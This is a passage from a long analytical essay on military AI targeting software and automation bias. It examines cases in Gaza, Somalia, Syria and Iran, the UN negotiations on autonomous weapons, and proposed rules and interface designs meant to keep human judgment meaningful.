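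On the available evidence, looser thresholds therefore explain more of the harm in Gaza than deference does. But they can't be neatly separated from the number of targets nominated. A rule about junior militants is of little use to an army that can name only 50 targets a year, and finding tens of thousands of junior militants to attack requires software. The rule may have created the demand for Lavender, or Lavender may have made the rule seem practical. The testimony that commanders were pressing for more targets favours the first explanation.

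### Somalia before and after Project Maven

The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to detect people, vehicles and other objects in drone video with computer vision. Employee protests led Google, its technology partner, to withdraw in 2018, and Palantir took over. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) looks for the program's effect on civilians in one of the first places that used it. The Intercept published the analysis in November 2026 jointly with Airwars, where Shabibi works. According to the Airwars version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, a date taken from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

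Airwars has recorded alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare two years before Maven's arrival with two years after it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts below from the article. The deaths per strike were calculated from those counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
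| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. Deadlier strikes account for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths, but this part is less certain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five, which implies about nine such strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second. With numbers this small, the rise could easily be chance.

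The most serious problem is that the rules for strikes changed before Maven arrived. According to The Intercept (2020), President Donald Trump designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017. The designation removed an Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Maven arrived about nine months later. The first two-year period therefore includes about fifteen months under the strict rule and nine under the looser one, while the whole second period falls under the looser rule. Around the same time, the administration let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military began using private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges all these changes.

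Any of them could raise the number of strikes, and the looser rule could also make each strike deadlier. At least one of the deaths that critics attribute to the looser rule happened before the software was introduced. An Amnesty International investigation, reported by The Intercept (2019), found that the rule created the conditions for a strike on 12 November 2017. The strike killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate farmland.

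A fairer test would compare strikes during the nine months under the loose rule without Maven with strikes in the months that followed. Maven would look much less important if strikes had already risen by the summer of 2017 and then stayed level. A second rise in early 2018 would strengthen the case against Maven, although commanders might also have taken nearly a year to make full use of the looser rule.

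Airwars's casualty records include strikes that local sources attribute to American forces but that the United States has never acknowledged. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* explains that broad criteria help researchers count covert American strikes, which the United States has sometimes passed off as the work of others, but can also lead researchers to attribute other forces' strikes to the United States.

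Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from its database, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents where the reporting was at least fair or the United States had confirmed the harm. The deaths in the two periods Shabibi compares add up to at least 104, which is more than Airwars' minimum for the entire campaign. Unless Airwars has revised its records, Shabibi's comparison must include some deaths for which the evidence is weaker. The Airwars page lists 244 to 407 deaths when every allegation is counted, while American forces have confirmed five. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that relaxed targeting standards may lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, so the official figure could become less reliable as strikes become more dangerous.

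How the early software would have affected an operator is also unclear. Bot Mutiny relays Manson's report that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone video. Low accuracy could also mean either that a model missed most of the trucks on a road and nominated too few targets, or that it mistook carts for trucks and nominated too many. The attitudes of the people who introduced the software are clearer. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

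Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, which is a fair reply to people who present greater precision as an established benefit. But the data could not have shown a benefit even if there had been one. Suppose Maven prevented a fifth of civilian deaths while the looser rules roughly quadrupled them. Somalia would have had 99 deaths without the software and 79 with it, and the published counts would be the same as they are now. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures to show that it had done so in Somalia. Palantir was also not yet in charge when the program began there.

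In Somalia, the loosening of human thresholds for using force is documented and came first. Maven may also have led to more target nominations, which would be consistent with the rise in strikes and with its aim of finding more targets. Whether operators deferred to the software is untested, because no public source describes how those at Baledogle responded to what it showed them.

### Strikes that nobody can sort

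Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes made without it under the same rules would address this problem. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The military may not be able to do it either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, covers American strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said publicly that month that Maven had helped identify the targets. In the same remarks, quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, Moore said the command had "certainly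 had more opportunities to target" in the previous 60 to 90 days.

One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student standing a few metres away. The military later confirmed the death and sent his family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

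Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and says that none examined the technology behind the choice of target. As a result, the military has no obvious way to learn whether Maven's nominations are wrong more or less often than an analyst's. This gap seems technically avoidable. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over part of Maven, said that the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence. If that disclosure stayed with a target through to the strike, investigators could at least separate the strikes that relied on AI-generated intelligence from those that didn't.

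Al-Rawi's death would be hard to classify even with perfect records. The missile hit the car, and he was beside it. If the car was a legitimate target, the mistake was overlooking him or accepting the risk to him, and Maven, if it correctly detected the car, would have contributed to his death without making an error.

### A vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. The case is unusual because an account exists of something Maven detected and human observers missed. According to Manson's book, which revealed Maven's part in the raid only in 2026, its computer vision software detected a vehicle while most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. The ground commander called in an attack.

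Shabibi connects this account to a man named Barakat, who was about 300 metres from the raid. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had finished a day's work at an olive press, and that the friends were driving him home when helicopters fired on them. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

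If both accounts are right, this is the clearest example in the public record of automation leading to a strike that would otherwise probably not have happened. People had overlooked the vehicle, the software found it, and an attack followed. To apply the baselines from the dispute about unaided soldiers, the same commander without the software would have had nothing to attack, at least until somebody else noticed the vehicle, and a person who knew that it carried three farm labourers would have let it pass.

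This strike is much weaker evidence that operators defer to the software. There was a vehicle there, and no one has reported that the software made a mistake in detecting it. The fatal judgement was that the people inside were a threat, and there is no public account of who made it or why. The software may have marked the vehicle as hostile, or it may only have drawn a box around it and left the threat to be judged by a commander whose soldiers were in the middle of a dangerous raid. Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", which suggests that the software did more than detect the vehicle.

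Barisha also shows how accurate detection by a machine can lead to more force. When a surveillance team misses a car, its passengers are spared by accident, whether they are civilians or fighters. Software that misses less removes that accidental protection, and the outcome then depends on how well people judge what the software has found. If the car had carried armed men coming to defend the compound, the same detection might have saved American lives, and hardly anyone would now describe it as a danger of automation.

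### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) puts the number of children at 123.

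The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. Air Force Times reports that, according to Amnesty International's study of satellite images, the building was inside the base until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone who looked it up would have known it was a school.

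The New York Times (2026) reported in March, based on leaks from the Pentagon's inquiry, that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates for the school strike from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied. An American official and a person familiar with the targeting gave The Washington Post a similar account, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Semafor reported that recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

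In July, CNN reported that the target-development software had alerts telling users to verify old intelligence again, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). CNN's three sources said that this contributed directly to the strike. Their account makes the deference explanation even less likely. If the sources are right, people overrode the software's warnings, which is the reverse of what the critics describe and resembles the Vincennes case more than the Patriot case.

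In the published accounts, the sources did not explain how common such alerts were. If thousands of old files carried one, staff may have learned to dismiss them. An alert that appears on nearly every target also does little to single out the school. Even then, somebody decided that the war could begin before anyone had cleared the backlog. In doing so, a human set a threshold for how recent the evidence had to be, rather than for how many bystanders could die.

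AI may still have played a part. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets in the campaign and helped to choose weapons for them. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether the system had been used to identify the school, but the Pentagon has not publicly answered. Software that puts a ten-year-old record in a new ranked list can make the record look recently assessed. Semafor describes Maven as condensing hours or days of planning into minutes, and an officer might have used some of that time to look at a recent photograph.

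Old data could have led to the same strike without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and officials blamed outdated maps and databases. On the other hand, software that compares satellite images over time, like the algorithms in Airwars' fictional attack, could have saved the school by flagging a new wall and entrance years earlier. The Minab strike was clearly unnecessary force, since practically nobody who knew that the building was full of children would have fired. It is much less clear whether the same officers would have avoided it without Maven.

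A published report could settle some of this. According to the CNN report on KEYT, investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and an official said the delay was because the failures went back years, involved several layers and needed further examination. At the start of July, an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the administration had neither formally released any findings nor directly accepted blame, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) made a similar point in September, but PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to expect no release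 before the elections of 3 November. The report had been almost finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

According to leaks, the inquiry concerns outdated data, ignored warnings and haste. Officials who leak have reasons to blame a database or a rival agency, and "human error" is a convenient finding for an armed force that is expanding its use of AI. But several news organisations with different sources have given consistent accounts, and none has produced evidence that an officer doubted the target but deferred to a machine.

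### What witnesses told Congress

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan forum of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI on 16 September 2026, with Minab as background. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported the main warning, that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control.

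The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, one each from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, Central Command or Palantir, so the hearing could clarify the critics' argument but was unlikely to reveal new facts about who had checked the school's coordinates.

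Human Rights Watch (2026) had argued in June that AI lets armed forces plan attacks at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions impossible, and that an attacker who deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use the lack of time as an excuse. It also argued that decision support can degrade human judgement, through automation bias among other causes. The argument about speed fits what is known about Minab fairly well if officials did skip the checks for expediency, but the leaks don't support the argument about degraded judgement.

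ProPublica quoted a critic named Bryant who saw a broader departure from the norms countries have tried to establish since the Second World War, with "zero accountability". That complaint is about the people who set the rules. A government that cares less about civilian deaths will check targets less with or without software. In a before-and-after comparison of its wars, the weaker checking will then look like an effect of whatever technology it bought in the same years.

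### More targets and fewer people to check them

The best-documented effects of targeting software are speed and scale, which can increase unnecessary force even if operators' trust in the software doesn't change. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency until recently, said that Maven allowed 1,000 targeting decisions to be made in an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets on the battlefield". He also said that a 20-person team at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, had outperformed the 2,000-person cell used for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour equally, they would have an average of 72 seconds for each one.

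Staffing may matter more than the hourly pace. In the war with Iran, American forces hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Spending 20 minutes on a last check of each would take about 333 hours of work, which 42 people on eight-hour shifts could do, so the pace alone did not make checking impossible. But 20 people on the same shifts would have less than ten minutes for each target, even if they did nothing else, whereas 2,000 people would have 16 hours. These staffing numbers are only illustrative, since Central Command has far more than 20 people to draw on. Time pressure depends on how many targets a force chooses to attack and how many people it keeps to check them, and a force can easily use all the labor automation saves to attack more targets.

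In the Carnegie essay of May 2026, the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky distinguishes more carefully than most writers between how software shapes people's responses and how it expands the scale of attack, treating them as different problems with different evidence. On people's responses, he cites the experiment in which Israeli personnel trusted software less than they trusted an intelligence officer, and says scholars have repeated the assumption of automation bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He presents his concern about scale as theory and offers no data for it.

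According to the theory, armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they lawfully could, partly out of mercy or prudence and partly because they could not find the rest. Software that finds the rest brings armies closer to the legal limit, so destruction can grow enormously even if every strike is lawful and no operator defers to the software. Shereshevsky adds that hostility makes this worse because it weakens the other reasons for holding back.

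Evidence from Gaza gives some support to the idea that a shortage of targets limits the use of force. The air force ran out of targets in 2014 and 2021, and the Gospel helped to remove that limit. But the +972 journalist Yuval Abraham has said that when targets ran out, the military bombed the same places twice to keep up the pressure. The shortage evidently did not restrain commanders much, although a second bomb on a ruined building probably kills fewer people than a first bomb on an inhabited one. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in such bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without decision-support systems.

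Not all of the added destruction would count as unnecessary force, because a fully informed commander might have ordered the same strikes. But a commander with 50 targets a year has to ask which are worth bombing, and learns about each one in the process, while a commander with hundreds a day can skip that step. The Guardian reported a change of this sort in Gaza, where senior Hamas leaders go into tunnels at the start of an offensive and systems such as the Gospel let the military find and attack a much larger pool of junior operatives. The average target became less important, but the bombs stayed the same size. Commanders still had to decide that these men were worth bombing in their homes, and no public record shows how many of those decisions anyone considered individually.

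## Rules and interface designs meant to preserve judgment

Governments and researchers have proposed many ways to make an operator's approval more than a formality. Rules can change who decides, when, and how many decisions each person faces, while interface designs change what the operator sees and in what order. Most of the rules are vague or voluntary, and most tests of the designs involved civilians doing tasks unrelated to weapons.

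### What "appropriate" judgement requires

US Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This requirement applies to the weapon and doesn't specify what an operator should check before firing. In the US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short directive. The directive also requires operators to use these weapons with "appropriate care" and within the law, which Deveraux says could apply to any weapon.

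Other parts of the directive are more concrete. The armed services must train operators to understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to fool it. A weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, according to Deveraux, it must get new instructions from a person, destroy itself or return to base. Relevant personnel must also be able to audit and explain the system, but this helps operators only if they get the explanation before they have to decide, which may be within a minute.

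The update the White House ordered in June 2026 had apparently not appeared by November, so the public text still doesn't define an appropriate level of judgment.

The US State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI, so that they understand its limits well enough to make judgements in context and reduce the risk of automation bias. Dozens of states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding.

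Training could make an operator more likely to notice a wrong recommendation, but its effect depends on what it teaches. Patriot crews, for example, had learned to trust their system. Awareness alone is also not enough, since Vicente and Matute's warnings only partly worked.

European civilian law has a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires providers of high-risk AI to help its overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. An analyst who knows about automation bias may still have only 20 seconds to review each name.

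### The UN text

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible rules for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft, said that states should take measures to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It separately called for interfaces that people can understand and for training in what the weapons can and can't do. It did not specify any measure against automation bias or any way to tell whether such a measure had worked.

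The draft also applied only to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, which left out some systems in which automation bias could matter. In a United Nations transcript of a meeting on the final text, the chair explained that coverage depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. An air-defence battery with an automatic mode would therefore probably be covered even while its crew approves every shot. The clause on automation bias would not cover software that only recommends targets to an analyst, because such software doesn't attack anything. This excludes systems such as the Gospel, where deference to software has caused much of the public concern.

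The draft became weaker during the last week of talks. On 3 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair changed a provision on understanding the weapons. The new wording would ensure only that understanding is possible, because understanding itself is "difficult to ensure". A manufacturer could therefore comply by supplying a clear manual, even if nobody on the crew had read it.

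The group adopted its report the next day (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others had secured the removal of references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. At the talks, Human Rights Watch (2026) had also urged states to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. Its account of the cuts doesn't mention automation bias, so that clause may have survived, but this doesn't prove that it did.

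Governments also disagree about what human control means. Türkiye said for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control of a weapon. Russia said states should decide their own forms and methods of control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting. A state could accept the text and still let a crew supervise an automatic battery that gives them six seconds to intervene.

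In November, the treaty's Review Conference had to decide whether to turn this work into binding law. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that most participating governments wanted new rules, but that the conference decides by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The states instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

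*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that on the last night of the conference, "negotiate" became "elaborate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the outcome a failure, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a significant step forward. The conference gave operators no new duties or safeguards. At the March talks, Stop Killer Robots had asked states in its statement *Box IV* (2026) to negotiate the draft's measures, including those on bias, into a legally binding instrument.

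### Limits on targets, area, duration and pace

Another kind of rule limits what the machine may do before anyone has to judge its output. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), proposes combining three kinds of control. Militaries would restrict how they use the weapon, including its targets and the duration and area of its operation. They would control the environment, for example by keeping civilians out. They would also ensure that people can supervise the weapon and intervene.

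Limits on area and duration make it more likely that what the operator knew at activation is still true when the weapon attacks. An operator can check a small area just before launch and reasonably expect it to stay much the same for half an hour. The limits also reduce the number of mistakes, even if the software is no more accurate. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre of a battlefield, and a drone's software mistakes one in 200 of them for a military vehicle. A drone that searches four square kilometres for half an hour will meet 20 civilian vehicles and make an average of 0.1 mistakes. If it searches 25 square kilometres for four hours, it will meet 1,000 and make an average of five.

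The ICRC wants stricter limits on targets than the UN group does. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would also restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A tank doesn't become a civilian object the way a bus can when it stops carrying soldiers. Earlier drafts of the UN text included the restriction, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

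This would remove some of the hardest judgements, because the machine would no longer have to work out what somebody is using an object for. If the rule also covered targeting software, it would stop the software from nominating an ordinary car such as the one in Kabul. But it wouldn't prevent mistakes about what an object is, so it would protect civilians only if the machine or the database put things in the right category. The Patriot software classified the Tornado as a missile, which is plainly a military object, and a database listed the Minab school as part of a naval base.

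The UN group's 2025 draft also mentions limits on the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself. Such a limit gives people a chance to notice a fault before the weapon repeats it many times. For targeting software, an equivalent rule would cap the nominations each reviewer receives per shift. An analyst who needs 20 minutes per file can review 24 in an eight-hour shift, so a cap of 24 would protect that time if commanders assigned no other work. The draft contains no such cap, and the evidence for one is indirect. Time pressure did not increase deference in *Split-Second Decisions*, so extra minutes may help only if the analyst can use them to examine something new, such as a recent photograph.

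No known controlled military experiment has compared crews with and without any of these limits. The case for limits on area and duration rests mainly on the simple, fairly strong argument that a weapon encountering fewer civilian objects has fewer chances to misclassify one.

### Settling the decision before activation

Deveraux argues that the debate concentrates too much on the last moments of an attack. People design a weapon, give it a mission and decide where and when to use it, so in Deveraux's view there is always a human in the loop. The Pentagon should therefore specify what a commander must do before activating an autonomous weapon. The framework has four parts:

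- **Certification:** Operators would earn a formal qualification through coursework and graded simulated missions, like the Army's existing course for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. One organisation would be responsible for doctrine and training.
- **Authority:** Policy would state which commanders may release which weapons. A division might control those that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or battalion the less controversial ones. If a trained and certified staff had planned a lawful attack, that would count as appropriate human judgement.
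- **Restrictions:** Staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. They would also have to say why the situation called for an autonomous weapon.
- **Accountability:** Units would have to report and investigate unintended engagements, and could share the results through a database like the one the military uses for aviation safety.

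The main change for operators is that they face the hardest questions while they still have time to answer them. Staff planning an attack can ask whether farm vehicles use a road, and put the road off limits if they do. Deveraux suggests that the Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones, but prefers to leave most restrictions to the commander of each mission. Deveraux thinks the weapons would be much less useful if they were allowed to attack only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles.

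A decision made this early, like certification before the fighting starts, can't account for later facts. Deveraux proposes limiting the weapon's time and area of operation, and requiring it to seek new guidance if it can't complete its mission within those limits. This works when a change prevents the weapon from completing its mission, but not when a civilian car enters the permitted area and looks like a target.

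"Appropriate judgement" could also be reduced to completed paperwork. If a certified staff and a full checklist satisfy the standard by definition, a staff that fills in the checklist by habit also satisfies it. Under the accountability part, investigators would compare the checklist with what happened, which could expose this problem. The accountability part would also begin to fill the gap that Airwars found in American assessments of civilian harm, but units would report only the mistakes they noticed.

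Deveraux supports the framework with historical and hypothetical missions rather than a trial. Deveraux deals mainly with weapons that attack without further approval and treats missile defence separately, as teamwork between people and machines. An air-defence crew or a targeting analyst would still have to judge a machine's output at the moment of decision, which is where interface design matters.

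### Making the operator think first

Designers have several ways to discourage an operator from simply accepting what the screen shows. Military evidence on them is thin.

| Design | What it changes | Closest military evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator answers before seeing the advice | The operator has an independent view to compare with it | Cadets at West Point answered first, but no group saw the advice first |
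| Advice appears only on request | The operator has to begin the assessment alone | None known |
| Screen shows uncertainty | The operator sees how far to trust a label | A laboratory simulation of combat identification |
| Screen shows contrary evidence | The operator sees reasons to hold fire | None known |
| Software explains its advice | The operator can examine the reasons | Israeli personnel, whose aversion to software fell |
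| Approval takes longer | The operator can't accept at once | None known |

In the best-known test of such designs, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions, some wrong. Three versions of the interface tried to force reflection by making people either answer before they saw the suggestion, click to request it, or wait for it. Two others showed the suggestion immediately, with either an explanation or a sign of the AI's uncertainty. A sixth had no AI.

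People followed wrong suggestions significantly less often with the three forcing designs than with the two that showed the suggestion immediately. But the designs that reduced this over-reliance most got the worst ratings. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than people who don't. An army that chose software by asking operators which version they liked might therefore reject the one that best prevented over-reliance. It would also have to check that the software worked for analysts who don't enjoy demanding thought.

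Choosing a meal is very different from choosing a target, and the experiments closest to combat are less encouraging. Holbrook and colleagues' participants also answered first, but they usually changed their answers when the robot disagreed. They had no way to check their initial answers. Asking people to answer first is more promising for an analyst who can reopen the imagery and call records before confirming an answer.

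Answering before seeing an AI's advice can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

An interface can make analysts more suspicious of all target nominations without improving their judgement. Suppose that ten of 100 nominations are wrong, and that a new interface makes analysts reject an extra 20% of both the right and the wrong ones. They will stop two more wrongful strikes, but also 18 that an informed person would have ordered. Unnecessary force falls, but randomly cancelling a fifth of all nominations would have much the same effect. A test of an interface should therefore report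 how often analysts reject wrong nominations and how often they reject right ones.

Advice on request suits decisions that have already reached the operator, such as whether a man described in a file is a fighter. It can't replace an alert about something nobody has noticed, such as an incoming missile, because the operator wouldn't know to ask. Designers could separate alerts from advice. The screen would show a fast object and its course immediately, but withhold the label "hostile" until the operator had looked at the track.

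### Showing doubt and giving reasons

Operators can allow for a system's uncertainty only if the screen shows it. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this with 24 people in a simulated task. Their identification aid recognised friendly soldiers with working transponders and labelled everyone else "unknown", much as a failed IFF check does for aircraft. The experimenters varied how reliable the "unknown" response was and told half of the participants its reliability. Those participants relied on the aid more appropriately than those who had to guess.

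An analyst needs the display to show what share of the people flagged by the classifier are fighters. In the invented town, that share was only 47%, although the classifier detected 90% of fighters. A screen that showed the 90% detection rate beside a man's name could lead the analyst to think he was almost certainly a fighter. The share depends on how many civilians live in the town as well as on the software, so somebody has to recalculate it when the software is used in a new place.

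Good calibration may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI's predictions about strangers' incomes. Their decisions did not become more accurate, because people also need knowledge that the machine lacks. A commander who learns that a nomination is only 47% likely to be right knows to hesitate, but still can't tell which of the flagged men is the civilian. Contrary evidence could help, such as a flight plan that matches the track, a recent photograph that shows a new wall, or the 120 other Jeeps that fit the description.

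Deveraux quotes Anthony Pfaff, director of the Army War College's research institute, who argues that explainability is likely to matter more than accuracy in making AI-enabled targeting trustworthy. Even very accurate models get some decisions wrong, and an explanation lets commanders assess the risk and adjust their controls. Deveraux doubts that modern machine learning can always supply such explanations and expects policy to rely more on audits after the fact.

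Explanations can also persuade people to accept AI advice without helping them judge it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people AI advice on law-school admission test questions and on whether reviews were positive or negative. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve their combined performance with the AI. The reduced aversion among Israeli personnel could be the same effect.

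Explanations may work better if they give the operator something to check. "This man matches the profile of a fighter" only restates the score, while "Cameras recorded him near the base three times" lets an analyst ask whether he delivers bread there. An experiment could test whether analysts would actually ask, by including cases where the file contains an innocent reason for the behavior cited in the explanation.

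### When delay costs lives

The strongest objection to slowing approval comes from air defence. Suppose a compulsory pause before firing spares six friendly aircraft, each with a crew of two, but lets three missiles through. The pause saves lives only if the missiles kill fewer than four people each on average. If they were aimed at a warship or a crowded base, the pause would probably lead to more deaths.

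A planned strike on a building allows more time for checks. The Minab school had been separate from the naval base for about ten years, so waiting an hour for a new photograph would have done the attackers little harm. A sensible rule would therefore set the delay according to the target, with none for an incoming missile and a longer one for a fixed site with an old file. Software could enforce this by blocking approval until someone had dated and reviewed the latest image. Officials reportedly ignored alerts before the Minab strike, which suggests that a reminder may not be enough. But a hard block would need an exception for urgent cases, and people could start using that exception routinely.

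Any required step can become routine. An analyst who has confirmed hundreds of accurate nominations may tick the box marked "I have reviewed the evidence" with little or no review. Airport X-ray screeners face a similar problem because real weapons are rare, so some airports use software that inserts images of fictitious weapons among the real bags to keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A military that planted false nominations during live operations would have to be certain of removing them before anyone fired, and analysts might begin to dismiss real targets as tests.

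Such requirements are easiest to impose before a military buys the software. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, a 2026 SIPRI report on procurement deals with the phase when buyers specify how people and machines will interact. A contract could require the supplier to show that crews using its interface reject more planted errors than crews using the old one, without rejecting more correct nominations. It could also require testing soldiers at the end of a long shift, because a design that works only for rested volunteers would fail when operators most need it.
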